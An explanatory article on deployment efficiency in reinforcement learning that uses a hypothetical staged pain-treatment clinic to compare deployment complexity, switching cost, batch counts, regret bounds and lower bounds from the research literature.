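# Deployment efficiency in reinforcement learning: learning a good policy from a few deployments

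## The setting: plenty of data, few changes of policy

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program, the learner, acts in an environment, collects rewards, and uses the record of what happened to act better later. The rule that picks its actions is its policy. In a computer game, the learner can freely change its policy after every move. In a hospital or a school, somebody has to check each new policy, install it and take responsibility for what it does, even though a policy already in use may produce thousands of records a day. A deployment is one period in which a fixed policy acts in the real environment, and the data from that period form a batch. Deployment efficiency, a measure for such settings, counts the deployments a learner needs to arrive at a good policy, and fewer is better.

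### Decisions in stages

Medicine has a natural example. *Adaptive randomization methods for sequential multiple assignment randomized trials* describes a two-stage trial by Somers and colleagues for people with cancer pain. The trial first randomly assigned each patient to either five sessions or one session of training in coping with pain. It then randomly assigned the next treatment from options that depended on the first course and on whether the patient had responded, defined as a 30% fall in pain score. A hypothetical clinic works the same way but has three stages, chooses between a full and a brief course at each stage, and takes in patients in groups of 200. It may revise its plan only between groups.

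The standard mathematical model of such a problem is the Markov decision process. At each stage the patient is in a state $s$, which includes everything the clinic takes into account, such as the pain score, the earlier courses and the response to them. The clinic takes an action $a$, the full or the brief course. It then receives a reward $r$, here the pain relief in that stage on a scale from 0 to 1, and the patient moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the present state and action. The number of decisions is the horizon $H$, which is 3 in the clinic. The record of one patient through all the stages is a trajectory, so each group yields 200 trajectories. A policy $\pi$, which physicians call a treatment regime, assigns an action to every state at every stage, and may choose the action at random with specified probabilities.

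The value of a policy, from state $s$ at stage $h$, is the average reward still to come:

$$V_h^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{h'=h}^{H} r_{h'}\,\Big|\,s_h=s,\ \pi\Big].$$

A companion function gives the value of taking action $a$ now and following $\pi$ from the next stage on, where $s'$ is the state that comes next:

$$Q_h^\pi(s,a)=r_h(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\big[V_{h+1}^\pi(s')\big].$$

This second formula, the Bellman equation, lets a planner work backwards. The planner finds the best action for every state at stage 3, uses the resulting values to find the best actions at stage 2, and continues back to the start.

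The clinic cannot plan this way at first, because it knows neither the transition probabilities nor the average rewards. It has to estimate them from its records, which depend on the treatments it gave. If every patient so far began with the brief course, more records of the same kind will not show how the full course would have worked for them. The clinic must explore, which means giving some patients the full course before it has evidence that this is better. Exploration is harder when treatment has several stages. A course that brings little relief at first may leave patients in a state where later treatment works well, and the clinic can learn about stage 3 only from patients who reach it. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a patient whose treatment fails at one stage may refuse to continue, which leaves too few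 records to find a good policy for the next.

### The loop

The clinic's work then runs in a cycle:

1. It deploys a policy $\pi_k$ and holds it fixed for one group of patients.
2. It adds the group's trajectories to those of all earlier groups.
3. It computes a candidate policy from the accumulated data, without treating anyone. This is the offline part of the work.
4. It tests the candidate, by estimates from the old records, by simulation, or by asking experts to look it over.
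5. It deploys the candidate as $\pi_{k+1}$ for the next group, or keeps the old policy if the candidate fails.

A fixed policy is a rule that stays the same, but it can prescribe different courses for patients with different pain scores. If the first fifty patients do badly on the full course, the fifty-first still gets whatever the policy would have prescribed for them on the first day.

The first batch of data often already exists. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the common case in which a learner replaces an older control system. The old system's logs train the first policy, that policy's data train the second, and so on. Step 4 is an advantage of working in batches, because separating the learning from the acting gives people time to evaluate a policy's performance and risks before it is deployed (Emedom-Nnamdi, Friesen and colleagues, *Knowledge Transfer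 from Teachers to Learners in Growing-Batch Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). A learner that updates its policy after every time step doesn't allow time for this.

Adaptive clinical trials already follow this kind of schedule. *The design of a Bayesian adaptive clinical trial of tranexamic acid* describes a trial in severely injured children that changes the share of patients on each dose six times, after 500, 750, 1,000, 1,250, 1,500 and 1,750 enrolments. The tuberculosis trial in *Evaluating newly approved drugs for multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (endTB)* starts adapting once each of its six arms has about 30 participants, and then updates about once a month. Both trials choose one treatment per patient, so the horizon is one. The exercise program in *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) makes many decisions per person. It sends activity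 suggestions with probability 0.5 during the first week, and from the second week on it updates its policy every Monday night.

### Why a new policy costs more than new data

The most obvious obstacle to changing a policy is review. Huang and colleagues note that a new recommendation strategy, teaching strategy or medical treatment has to pass several internal tests before release, while a system with many users can gather a large sample quickly. Regulators may add a review of their own. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets the maker of a medical device that uses AI describe its planned modifications in advance, along with the methods for developing and validating them and an assessment of their impact. The FDA reviews the plan once, and the maker then needs no new submission for each change that the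 plan describes. This makes planned updates easier, but the maker still has to validate each one. Some changes also still trigger a new submission, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

Installing a new policy on a robot can also require physical work on the hardware and a long wait, while collecting trajectories afterwards is easy by comparison. *What Matters for Batch Online Reinforcement Learning in Robotics?* (Dong, Mirchandani and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to freeze a robot's policy while it works: training during deployment is hard in practice, and batches separate training from deployment. *MBCAL* (2019), a method for recommender systems, assumes that such systems typically can't be updated continuously. If the policy runs on many devices with little bandwidth or memory, every update also has to reach all of them.

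In education, the academic calendar largely determines how often a policy can change. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback* (2023) draws on data from a tutoring system that 1,288 students used in a university statistics course over five academic years, with different policies in different years. The measure of success was the change in a student's grade between two exams. In *HOPE*, Gao, Sanz Ausin and colleagues (2023) stress that in teaching and medicine the outcome that matters usually arrives only when the whole trajectory is complete. A learner updated in the middle of the term would therefore have little outcome data to learn from. But hundreds of students can study in the same term, and patients in a trial can undergo treatment in parallel, so a large batch takes hardly longer to collect than a small one.

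A bad policy also does harm while it runs. *Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) adds that it drives away the people who would have supplied the next batch. In the paper's model, each subject brings in some number of subjects for the next round. Suppose the learner's policy settles down in the long run. If subjects under that policy bring in one newcomer or fewer on average, the pool almost surely dies out, except when everyone brings in exactly one. If they bring in more than one on average, the pool has some chance of growing geometrically and otherwise dies out. The model is crude, since enrolment depends only on each subject's own last experience, but it gives a reason for caution apart from ethics, because a clinic that explores recklessly in its second group may have no third group to learn from.

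### Between offline and online learning

This setting lies between two better-known ones, online and offline learning. In online learning, the learner updates its policy as it acts, often after every step. In offline learning, it must produce a policy from one fixed dataset, with no further contact with the environment. *Sample-Efficiency in Multi-Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Johnson, Pike-Burke and Rebeschini, 2023) puts both on a single scale by dividing $n$ data points into $K$ batches. Learning is offline when $K=1$, and when $K=n$ the learner can react to every data point. The clinic is close to the offline end.

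This loop predates the current interest in it and has several names. Johnson and colleagues trace "growing batch" to a 2012 survey by Lange, Gabel and Riedmiller, but prefer "multi-batch" because "batch reinforcement learning" alone usually means the offline case. Roboticists have recently called it "batch online" learning.

An off-policy algorithm can learn from data that other policies gathered, while an on-policy algorithm discards its data after each update. Most off-policy algorithms reuse old data but also deploy a new policy at nearly every update, so in practice they still use many deployments.

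Yin, Wang and Wang (2025), in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, argue that most real problems are offline because experiments in the real environment are often unsafe, illegal or costly. They present learning with a few changes of policy as a way to overcome the limits of offline learning. Laroche and Tachet des Combes argue that real services never stop at one policy update. They therefore consider a method that makes the safest use of a single batch short-sighted, because it ignores what the next policy will contribute to later batches.

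### What the batch does not contain

The main limitation of offline learning is that it cannot find out about actions that nobody took. Coverage is how well a batch represents the states and actions that a candidate policy would visit. Yin and colleagues express it through the ratio $d_h^\pi(s,a)/d_h^\mu(s,a)$, where $d_h^\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that the candidate $\pi$ reaches state $s$ and takes action $a$ at stage $h$, and $d_h^\mu(s,a)$ is the same probability for the policy $\mu$ that gathered the data. Suppose 1% of the clinic's patients reached a certain state and then had the full course, while the candidate would send 40% that way. The ratio is 40, so each of those patients' records has to represent 40 patients under the candidate. Theorists sometimes assume that the ratio stays bounded for every policy. A much weaker assumption is only that the data include the states and actions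 that one optimal policy would visit.

Poor coverage makes estimates noisy, and because learners pick the action with the highest estimate, the noise leads them to expect too much. Suppose two courses are both truly worth 0.5, one with plenty of records and one with none. The learner knows the first value well but has to guess the second, and its guess is equally likely to be 0.3 too high or 0.3 too low. The higher of the two estimates is then 0.8 half the time and 0.5 the other half, which averages 0.65. So the learner expects, on average, 0.15 more than it will get, even though its guesses are right on average. The Bellman equation then carries this surplus back to the previous stage, where the same thing can happen again.

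Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named the underlying fault extrapolation error, in which the learner gives unrealistic values to combinations of state and action that its data lack. They demonstrated it on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with a standard off-policy algorithm called DDPG. In one experiment, two copies of the algorithm trained on exactly the same stream of data, but only one of them chose the actions. The other copy did far worse in every trial. In another experiment, the algorithm trained on a million steps of data from a trained expert. It soon began choosing actions the expert never took, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn. The expert's data did not prevent this because they contained no examples of what goes wrong.

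Only the copy that acted could correct its overestimates. When it overrated an action, it tried the action, got a poor result, and lowered its estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues remark that overestimation can even help an online learner, as a sort of optimism that leads it to explore situations it has little data on. A learner with few deployments also gets the correction, but late. If the clinic's candidate overrates the full course for some kind of patient, every such patient in the next group receives it before the estimate can change. Emedom-Nnamdi and colleagues give this as a reason why agents that deploy rarely tend to do worse than fully online ones.

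An offline learner can reduce its risk by staying close to what its data contain, but then it never finds anything much better. A learner with deployments left can also use one to collect the missing data. *Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* (2026), a study of teaching policies, found that estimates of a new policy's value disagreed when the policy was very different from the one that produced the logs. It recommends building deliberate exploration into the logging policy.

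### The linear decision process

To prove how many deployments a learner needs, theorists want a model in which coverage has a simple form. A table with one entry for each state and action is simple, but its size grows with the number of states, and a clinic that records pain on a fine scale has a great many. Most of the theory therefore uses the linear Markov decision process, or linear MDP. In the version of Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, a known function $\phi(s,a)$ describes each state and action by $d$ numbers, its features, and both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in them:

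$$r_h(s,a)=\langle\phi(s,a),\theta_h\rangle,\qquad P_h(s'\mid s,a)=\langle\phi(s,a),\mu_h(s')\rangle.$$

The learner knows $\phi$ but has to discover $\theta_h$ and $\mu_h$.

Three features and two actions are enough to see how it works. Suppose a course of treatment can go in three ways (recovery, plateau or relapse) and the features are the chances of each. For a certain patient at stage 1 the full course has features $(0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$ and the brief course $(0.2, 0.5, 0.3)$. Recovery brings a reward of 1, a plateau 0.5 and a relapse 0, so the full course earns 0.75 on average in this stage and the brief course 0.45. Each of the three outcomes also has its own distribution over next states. Say that under the policy in use the later stages are worth 1.6 after a recovery, 1.0 after a plateau and 0.4 after a relapse. Adding the immediate rewards gives the weights $w=(2.6, 1.5, 0.4)$, and then

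$$Q(\text{full})=0.6\cdot 2.6+0.3\cdot 1.5+0.1\cdot 0.4=2.05,\qquad Q(\text{brief})=1.39.$$

The same three weights serve every patient at that stage, whatever the pain score, because a patient's state enters only through the features. Another policy would have different weights, but still only three per stage. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation Under Adaptivity Constraints* (2021) calls this property the core idea behind almost all algorithms and analyses for linear MDPs. It turns learning into a regression with $d$ unknowns. Jin and colleagues use it to bound their algorithm's regret (the reward it loses while learning, compared with the best policy) by a quantity that does not depend on the number of states.

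Coverage now depends on which directions the feature vectors in the data span. If all 200 patients in a batch were like this one and had the brief course, the data would determine only one combination of the weights, $0.2w_1+0.5w_2+0.3w_3=1.39$. The true weights satisfy this equation, but so do $(3.0, 1.4, 0.3)$, which would make the full course worth 2.25, and $(0.2, 2.1, 1.0)$, which would make it worth 0.85. Jin and colleagues measure coverage with the matrix $\Lambda=\lambda I+\sum\phi\phi^\top$, where the sum runs over the feature vectors in the data. In the direction $\phi$, $1/(\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi)$ acts as an effective sample size. With $\lambda=1$, it is about 203 for the brief course and about 4 for the full one.

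To use the model, somebody has to supply the right features in advance, and real transitions are seldom exactly linear in them. When the transitions are only approximately linear, the guarantee of Jin and colleagues gains a term that grows in proportion to the number of steps, so more data do not remove the error. Their algorithm also recomputes its policy before every trajectory, which in the clinic would mean a new treatment plan for each of the 200 patients.

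### Counting policies as well as steps

For a long time few researchers regarded that as a fault, because they usually measured sample efficiency, which counts how much data a learner uses, however many policies gathered it. In *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization*, Matsushima, Furuta and colleagues (2020) proposed a second measure, which they called deployment efficiency. If a learner deploys $K$ policies and each gathers $B$ steps of experience, sample efficiency depends on the product $K\times B$ and deployment efficiency on $K$ alone. A million deployments of one step each and ten deployments of 100,000 steps each use the same amount of data, so they count the same under sample efficiency. But if each new policy needed a week of review, the reviews would take about 19,000 years in the first case and ten weeks in the second.

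Popular algorithms turned out to use many deployments. On standard simulated robots, Matsushima and colleagues count half a million to a million deployments for soft actor-critic, an off-policy method known for its sample efficiency, and 100 to 300 for ME-TRPO, which learns a model of the environment. Their own algorithm, BREMEN, used five to ten. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older methods, since nothing is lost by deploying a new policy in a simulator and their designers had no reason to limit deployments. Users can also change how often an algorithm collects fresh data, as Matsushima and colleagues acknowledge.

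They did not claim that the practice was new either. Older "semi-batch" algorithms had alternated between gathering a large batch of data and updating the policy thoroughly, though researchers had rarely studied them with neural networks. The 2020 paper added a number to report. It left open how large a batch may be, which matters because a learner with unlimited data in each deployment could in principle try every policy at once.

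## Deciding what counts as a deployment

The formal version of deployment efficiency, which Huang and colleagues call deployment complexity, limits the size of a batch. The other two counts in use are the number of batches and the switching cost. The three can differ widely for the same algorithm.

### The definition

Let $J(\pi)$ be the average total reward of a trajectory under policy $\pi$. An algorithm has deployment complexity $K$ in linear MDPs if, for every linear MDP, every accuracy $\varepsilon>0$ and every failure probability $\delta$ between 0 and 1, it returns a policy $\pi_K$ after $K$ deployments of at most $N$ trajectories each, and two conditions hold:

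- (a) With probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy is $\varepsilon$-optimal, which means that $J(\pi_K)\ge\max_\pi J(\pi)-\varepsilon$.
- (b) $N$ is polynomial in $d$, $H$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $\log(1/\delta)$. The algorithm fixes it before the first deployment and can't change it afterwards.

In the clinic, total pain relief lies between 0 and 3. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the final treatment plan must come within 0.1 of the best possible plan in at least 95% of runs. Because the same $K$ has to work for every $\varepsilon$, a clinic that wants ten times the accuracy treats more patients in each group but cannot add groups.

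The polynomial limit excludes two shortcuts. In the first, the learner deploys a mixture of so many policies that one is sure to be nearly optimal, runs each often enough to measure its value, and finishes after a single deployment. If the clinic sorts its patients into ten states at each stage, it has $2^{10}$ possible rules for one stage and $2^{30}$ policies, about a billion, for all three. Testing each policy on 100 patients would require about 100 billion patients in that deployment.

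The second shortcut is to pick every action at random. The learner can then evaluate any candidate policy using the patients whose treatments matched it. With two courses to choose from at each of three stages, one patient in eight matches. This is practical, and trials that randomize patients again at each stage rely on it. With 20 stages, only about one patient in a million matches, so the limit on $N$ matters most when the horizon is long.

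Huang and colleagues fix $N$ in advance because a new policy takes a long time to prepare. An operator can't swap policies the moment enough data have arrived, and a very short deployment would waste the preparation. They therefore assume that all deployments are about equally large, and large enough to make the preparation time negligible. A polynomial $N$ can still be far more patients than any clinic will see. They acknowledge this and leave a version with a tighter cap on $N$ to future work.

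### Several policies in one deployment

Under this definition, a mixture of policies counts as one deployment. Huang and colleagues compare it to a randomized experiment on a population of users. A mixture draws one policy for each trajectory and follows it throughout. If the clinic mixes "always the full course" and "always the brief course" in equal parts, half of its patients get three full courses in a row, compared with one in eight if it tosses a coin at each stage. Over a long horizon, a mixture can regularly reach states that coin tosses at each stage would almost never reach.

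Counting a mixture as one deployment greatly reduces the total. Qiao, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with loglog(T) Switching Cost*, give an exploration algorithm that runs at most $2HSA$ deterministic policies, where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ the number of actions. For the clinic, with $H=3$, $S=10$ and $A=2$, the limit is 120 policies. The learner can choose $SA$ policies before running any of them, so it can run them side by side. Qiao and Wang (2022), in *Near-Optimal Deployment Efficiency in Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, therefore count the same algorithm as $2H$ deployments, or six for the clinic.

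Six is the right number if the burden is installing the software or waiting for the next group of patients. If an ethics committee reads every treatment plan, it must read 20 plans for a mixture of 20, and the right number is closer to 120. The choice also affects how few deployments are possible in theory, because a learner restricted to deterministic policies needs a number of deployments that grows with $d$ as well as $H$.

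### Batches and switches

The older measure is switching cost, the number of times the acting policy changes. If $\pi_t$ is the policy for trajectory $t$ and there are $T$ trajectories in all, it equals

$$N_{\text{switch}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\mathbf 1\{\pi_t\ne\pi_{t+1}\}.$$

The learner may look at the data after every trajectory and decide whether to switch. A third measure is the number of batches. The learner may revise its plan at checkpoints, and a batch is the period between one checkpoint and the next. The checkpoints are usually scheduled in advance, and the batches may differ in length. In the tranexamic acid trial, for example, the first batch is twice as long as the second.

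| Count | What adds one | Timing | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment complexity | A batch of $N$ trajectories | Fixed in advance, all batches equally large | Groups of similar size, such as school terms |
| Number of batches | A period between checkpoints | Usually fixed in advance, lengths may differ | Trials with planned interim reviews |
| Switching cost | A change of policy | Any time, as data arrive | Systems in which a change is expensive but a replacement is ready at once |

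A low switching cost doesn't guarantee few batches. A learner that checks its data after every patient for a year and changes its policy twice has a switching cost of 2, but somebody has to keep sending it data all year and be ready to change the policy at any moment. A learner can also have a high switching cost with few batches, as Qiao and colleagues point out. It may run 60 policies one after another within a single batch, in an order it chose beforehand, and so switch 59 times without reacting to any data.

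*Batched Kernelized Bandits* (2026) studies problems where the reward is a smooth function of the action. Its worst-case results are essentially the same whether the batch lengths are fixed in advance or chosen by the learner as it goes.

### A good final policy or good results on the way

Deployment complexity takes no account of the reward that the learner earns before it finishes. For a simulator or a robot in a laboratory this is reasonable, but in the clinic every patient on a poor plan counts. Regret measures the loss:

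$$\text{Regret}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(V_1^*(s_1)-V_1^{\pi_t}(s_1)\big),$$

where $V_1^*(s_1)$ is the value of the best policy from the starting state. In the worst case, regret of order $\sqrt T$ is the best that any learner can guarantee, even one that changes its policy after every trajectory. Leaving constants aside, that is a loss of 1,000 over a million trajectories.

Low regret leads to a good final policy. If the learner picks one of its past policies at random, that policy's average shortfall is the regret divided by $T$. Huang and colleagues apply this conversion to an earlier algorithm for linear MDPs and find that the algorithm needs $O(dH\log(dH/\varepsilon))$ switches for accuracy $\varepsilon$. The number of switches grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, which the definition of deployment complexity doesn't allow.

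Exploring first and then committing to one policy leads to more regret than adapting throughout. Suppose a learner explores for $n$ of its $T$ trajectories without regard to reward, then follows the best policy it has found. It loses up to $n$ while exploring. The chosen policy typically falls short of the optimum by about $1/\sqrt n$ per trajectory, so the learner loses about $T/\sqrt n$ over the remaining trajectories. The two losses balance at $n=T^{2/3}$. With a million trajectories, the learner explores for 10,000, losing up to 10,000 in that phase and about as much again afterwards. The total is about twenty times the 1,000 that a fully adaptive learner loses. Qiao and colleagues achieve regret of order $T^{2/3}$ this way with $O(HSA)$ switches. They also prove that an algorithm needs at least order $HSA$ switches for its average loss per trajectory to shrink to zero.

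### Why equal batches make regret large

The conflict between low regret and equal batches appears even with one decision and two treatments. Suppose one treatment always brings full relief, worth 1, and the other brings none, and the clinic doesn't know which is which. It divides $T$ patients into $K$ equal batches. If it guesses wrong for the first batch, it can't switch treatments until the batch ends, so it loses $T/K$. If it splits the batch evenly between the treatments, it loses half of that for certain. To keep this loss down to $\sqrt T$, the clinic needs $K$ of order $\sqrt T$, which is about 1,000 deployments for a million patients.

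Qiao and Wang write, "No optimal-regret online learners can be deployment efficient." These learners cannot meet the requirement that batches have similar sizes, so Qiao and Wang consider switching cost and the number of batches better measures when the aim is low regret.

With growing batches, the clinic can manage with very few. This idea comes from work on multi-armed bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly chooses among several actions, called arms, and no choice affects the next situation. In each batch the learner tries all remaining arms equally often, and at the end it discards those that are clearly worse. After $n$ trajectories, the surviving arms are within about $1/\sqrt n$ of the best. A batch that begins after $n$ trajectories and ends at $m$ therefore loses at most about $m/\sqrt n$. If batch $k$ ends at $T^{1-2^{-k}}$, this loss is about $\sqrt T$ for every batch:

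| Batch | Ends at trajectory | Length | Largest loss per trajectory | Largest loss in the batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 31,623 | 30,623 | 0.0316 | 968 |
| 3 | 177,828 | 146,205 | 0.0056 | 822 |
| 4 | 421,697 | 243,869 | 0.0024 | 578 |
| 5 | 1,000,000 | 578,303 | 0.0015 | 891 |

The total is about 4,260, again ignoring constants. Five equal batches of 200,000 could lose about 201,000 by the same calculation, nearly all of it in the first batch.

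The number of batches grows only as $\log\log T$, because each batch halves the gap between the exponent and 1. A trillion trajectories would take only one more batch than a million would. But the schedule is very uneven, and the last batch alone covers 58% of all patients. A clinic with groups of 200, or a school with the same number of students each year, can't arrange its batches this way.

The method also assumes that the learner keeps full records from one batch to the next. *Few Batches or Little Memory, But Not Both* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a learner with $W$ bits of memory and $A$ arms needs at least order $A/W$ batches for near-optimal regret. To do well on every problem, the learner has to gather about $A$ bits of information about which arms are good, and it can carry at most $W$ bits from one batch to the next. This limit doesn't affect a clinic that keeps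 every record, but it could affect a system with millions of items to recommend and little fast memory.

### From single treatments to whole policies

A simple way to carry arm elimination over to several stages is to treat each deterministic policy as an arm. The clinic would then have about a billion arms, and both the regret and the number of switches would grow with that figure. Qiao and colleagues avoid this by letting all policies share the same data. Their algorithm, APEVE, keeps a set of candidate policies and repeats three steps in stages of growing length:

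1. It explores one layer at a time, and for each state and action it runs the candidate that seems most likely to reach them. It sets aside transitions that it hardly ever sees, because no remaining candidate can depend on them much.
2. It explores again with the help of this first rough model and estimates the transition probabilities more precisely.
3. It computes the value of every candidate from the model. If these estimates are accurate to within $\varepsilon_k$, it removes each candidate that trails the best by more than $2\varepsilon_k$.

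The best policy survives, and every other surviving policy is within $4\varepsilon_k$ of it. The next stage therefore loses at most $4\varepsilon_k$ per trajectory, and the losses add up as they did for single treatments. The regret is of order $\sqrt{H^5S^2AT}$, ignoring logarithms and a smaller term, with $O(HSA\log\log T)$ switches at times fixed in advance. A matching lower bound shows that any algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt T$ needs at least that order of switches. The proof builds a decision process that is as hard as a bandit with order $HSA$ arms. A refined version of APEVE needs only $O(H+\log\log T)$ batches, since it can run many policies within one batch.

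Qiao and colleagues remark that $\log\log T$ is in practice a constant, since it is only about 5.2 even when $T$ is $10^{82}$, the number of atoms in the observable universe. However, the regret bound includes a lower-order term, $S^3A^2H^5\,T^{1/4}$. For the clinic, with constants and logarithms left out, this term exceeds the total relief that could be earned until there have been about 22 million patients, so the theorem guarantees nothing before then. APEVE also has to go through every remaining policy one by one, which Qiao and colleagues call a weakness.

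*Regret-Optimal Q-Learning with Low Cost for Single-Agent and Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents an algorithm with near-optimal regret and a shorter start. The amount of data it needs before its guarantee holds grows only linearly with $S$ and $A$. The tradeoff is that it makes on the order of $\log T$ switches, more than APEVE's $\log\log T$.

Both algorithms work with tables of states. For problems with features, *Logarithmic Switching Cost in Reinforcement Learning beyond Linear MDPs* (Qiao, Yin and Wang, 2023) uses a doubling rule. The learner tracks the determinant of each layer's coverage matrix $\Lambda$. This determinant grows most when data arrive in a direction that earlier data covered badly. The learner computes a new policy only when some layer's determinant has doubled since the last switch. With features of length at most 1 and $\lambda=1$, the determinant starts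 at 1 and can't exceed $(1+T/d)^d$, so each layer can trigger at most $d\log_2(1+T/d)$ switches. Over $H$ layers this gives $O(dH\log T)$ switches. In the clinic, with three features and a million patients, the limit is about 165 switches.

The guarantee extends beyond linear MDPs, requiring only that the Bellman equation turns linear value functions into nearly linear ones. The same paper proves that any algorithm whose average loss shrinks to zero needs at least order $dH$ switches. Qiao and Wang prove that regret of order $\sqrt T$ in linear MDPs requires at least order $dH\log\log T$ switches. These results leave a gap between $\log T$ and $\log\log T$.

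All of these bounds are for the worst case, in which the best action may be only slightly better than the next. *The Best of Both Worlds* (Velegkas, Yang and Karbasi, 2022) shows that if the best action is better than the others by a clear gap in every state, regret grows only as a power of $\log T$, with $O(\log T)$ switches. The regret bound is inversely proportional to the smallest gap, so it helps little when two actions are almost equally good.

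### When rewards change over time

The growing schedule works because what the learner discovers early stays true. If rewards can change arbitrarily, a treatment that did well last year may do badly this year, and a learner committed to one policy for 578,000 trajectories can't respond. *Near-Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Switching Costs* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) analyzes the worst case, in which an adversary sets the losses in every trajectory and the learner sees only the losses of the actions it takes. With $n$ switches, regret is at least of order $T\sqrt{HSA/n}$. If the learner switches only $\log\log T$ times, its regret therefore grows almost in proportion to $T$, and regret of order $\sqrt T$ requires a switch at nearly every trajectory.

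If each switch also incurs a fixed penalty, the best compromise is about $T^{2/3}$ switches and regret of order $T^{2/3}$. For a million trajectories, this is 10,000 switches, or one every hundred trajectories. Shi and colleagues give algorithms that come close to this limit. For bandits, *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (2026) puts the optimal rate slightly lower, at $(T/\log T)^{2/3}$.

The barrier depends on what the learner can observe. *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) notes that if the learner also sees the losses the other actions would have incurred, regret stays at order $\sqrt T$ despite switching costs. For example, an investor can look up the prices of stocks she didn't buy, but a physician generally can't observe how a patient would have fared on the other treatment.

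### When someone else sets the dates

In practice, the learner often cannot choose the schedule. For example, a trial may release its outcome data only at irregular review dates. In *Adversarially Batched Online Learning*, Qiao and Wu (2026) study how much regret an arbitrary schedule causes. For bandits with fixed reward distributions, the regret depends on $\alpha$, the largest ratio of a batch's length to the amount of data gathered before it. Their algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{\alpha AT}$, apart from logarithms, and for some schedules no algorithm can do better. If no batch is much longer than all the data before it, the learner does about as well as one that can change its policy at any time. A batch 100 times as long as all earlier data can multiply the regret by ten.

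The algorithm goes through the remaining arms in turn. As batches end, it merges short ones until the merged batch is at least twice as long as the one before, and only then removes the arms that trail by a clear margin.

If an adversary sets the losses, Qiao and Wu find that batch lengths $b_1,\dots,b_K$ give regret of order $\sqrt{b_1^2+\dots+b_K^2}$, up to factors that depend on the number of actions. This is smallest when the batches are equal, so the ranking of the two schedules for a million trajectories reverses. The five equal batches give about 447,000 and the five growing ones about 645,000. Neither figure is good, and with equal batches the regret falls only as $T/\sqrt K$, which agrees with the tradeoff that Shi and colleagues found. A learner that is not told the dates in advance can reach the same order of regret as one that knows them all.

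A clinic that chooses its own dates may lack the information to choose them well. Jiang and Ma (2025), in *The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits*, study two treatments whose effects vary with the patient's characteristics. The best schedule depends on how many patients respond almost equally well to both treatments, because this affects how difficult the problem is. With two batches, one characteristic, and effects that change at a bounded rate, a very short first batch is enough if one treatment is clearly better for each patient. If the treatments are nearly equal for some patients, Jiang and Ma's formulas put the best first batch between $T^{0.6}$ and $T^{0.75}$ patients, where $T$ is the total number of patients. For a million patients, that is roughly 4,000 to 32,000.

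The clinic must choose the length of its first batch before it has any data on which case it is in. Jiang and Ma compare the clinic's regret with that of a learner that knows the difficulty from the start. In this example, even the best compromise multiplies the regret by about $T^{0.24}$ in the worst case, which is a factor of 28 for a million patients, ignoring constants and logarithms. The penalty shrinks as the number of batches rises and disappears, apart from logarithms, when that number reaches order $\log\log T$. A learner that can change its policy after every patient avoids this penalty.

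## Budgeting the number of deployments

After deciding what to count, a clinic or company has to decide how many deployments to plan for. In the worst case, the number needed grows with the horizon, and collecting more data in each deployment reduces it only slowly.

### A lock with sixty layers

In a combination lock problem with 60 layers, the learner chooses among ten actions in each layer. One action leads to the next layer, and the other nine lead to a dead end that lasts for the rest of the trajectory. The learner earns a reward only if it chooses all 60 actions correctly in a single trajectory. It can recognize a dead end once it is in one, but nothing indicates in advance which action is right.

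Suppose each deployment gathers a million trajectories and the first policy acts at random. One trajectory in ten passes the first layer, one in a hundred passes the second, and about ten of the million pass the fifth. The chance that none passes the fifth is about 1 in 22,000. The ten that pass all took the same five actions, which are therefore the start of the combination. In the next deployment, the policy repeats those five actions and then acts at random, and about ten trajectories pass layer 10. At five layers per deployment, opening the lock takes twelve deployments.

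Larger batches help very little, because collecting ten times as many trajectories lets the learner pass only one more layer per deployment. To finish in six deployments, it would have to pass ten layers in each, which takes $10^{11}$ trajectories per deployment. Finishing in one deployment would take about $10^{61}$ trajectories.

A learner that may deploy only one deterministic policy at a time needs many more deployments. All its trajectories take the same actions, so a million of them reveal no more than one. Each deployment follows the known part of the combination and tests a single action in the first unknown layer. If the action is right, the trajectories go on to test one action in the next layer; otherwise the deployment ends there. The learner tries 4.5 wrong actions per layer on average, so it needs about 270 deployments, or 540 in the worst case.

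Both learners have enough data. A learner that could change its policy after every trajectory would open the lock with about 270 trajectories, while the twelve deployments use twelve million.

### The two lower bounds

Huang and colleagues prove lower bounds on deployment complexity, which show that no algorithm can avoid this kind of cost in every linear MDP. If the learner may deploy only deterministic policies, it needs at least order $dH$ deployments in the worst case. If it may deploy any policy, including a mixture, it still needs at least order

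$$\frac{H}{\lceil \log_d (NH)\rceil}.$$

The second bound implies that no constant number of deployments is always enough without further assumptions about the problem. Matsushima and colleagues had reported using five to ten deployments on simulated robots, which suggested that a constant number might be enough in general.

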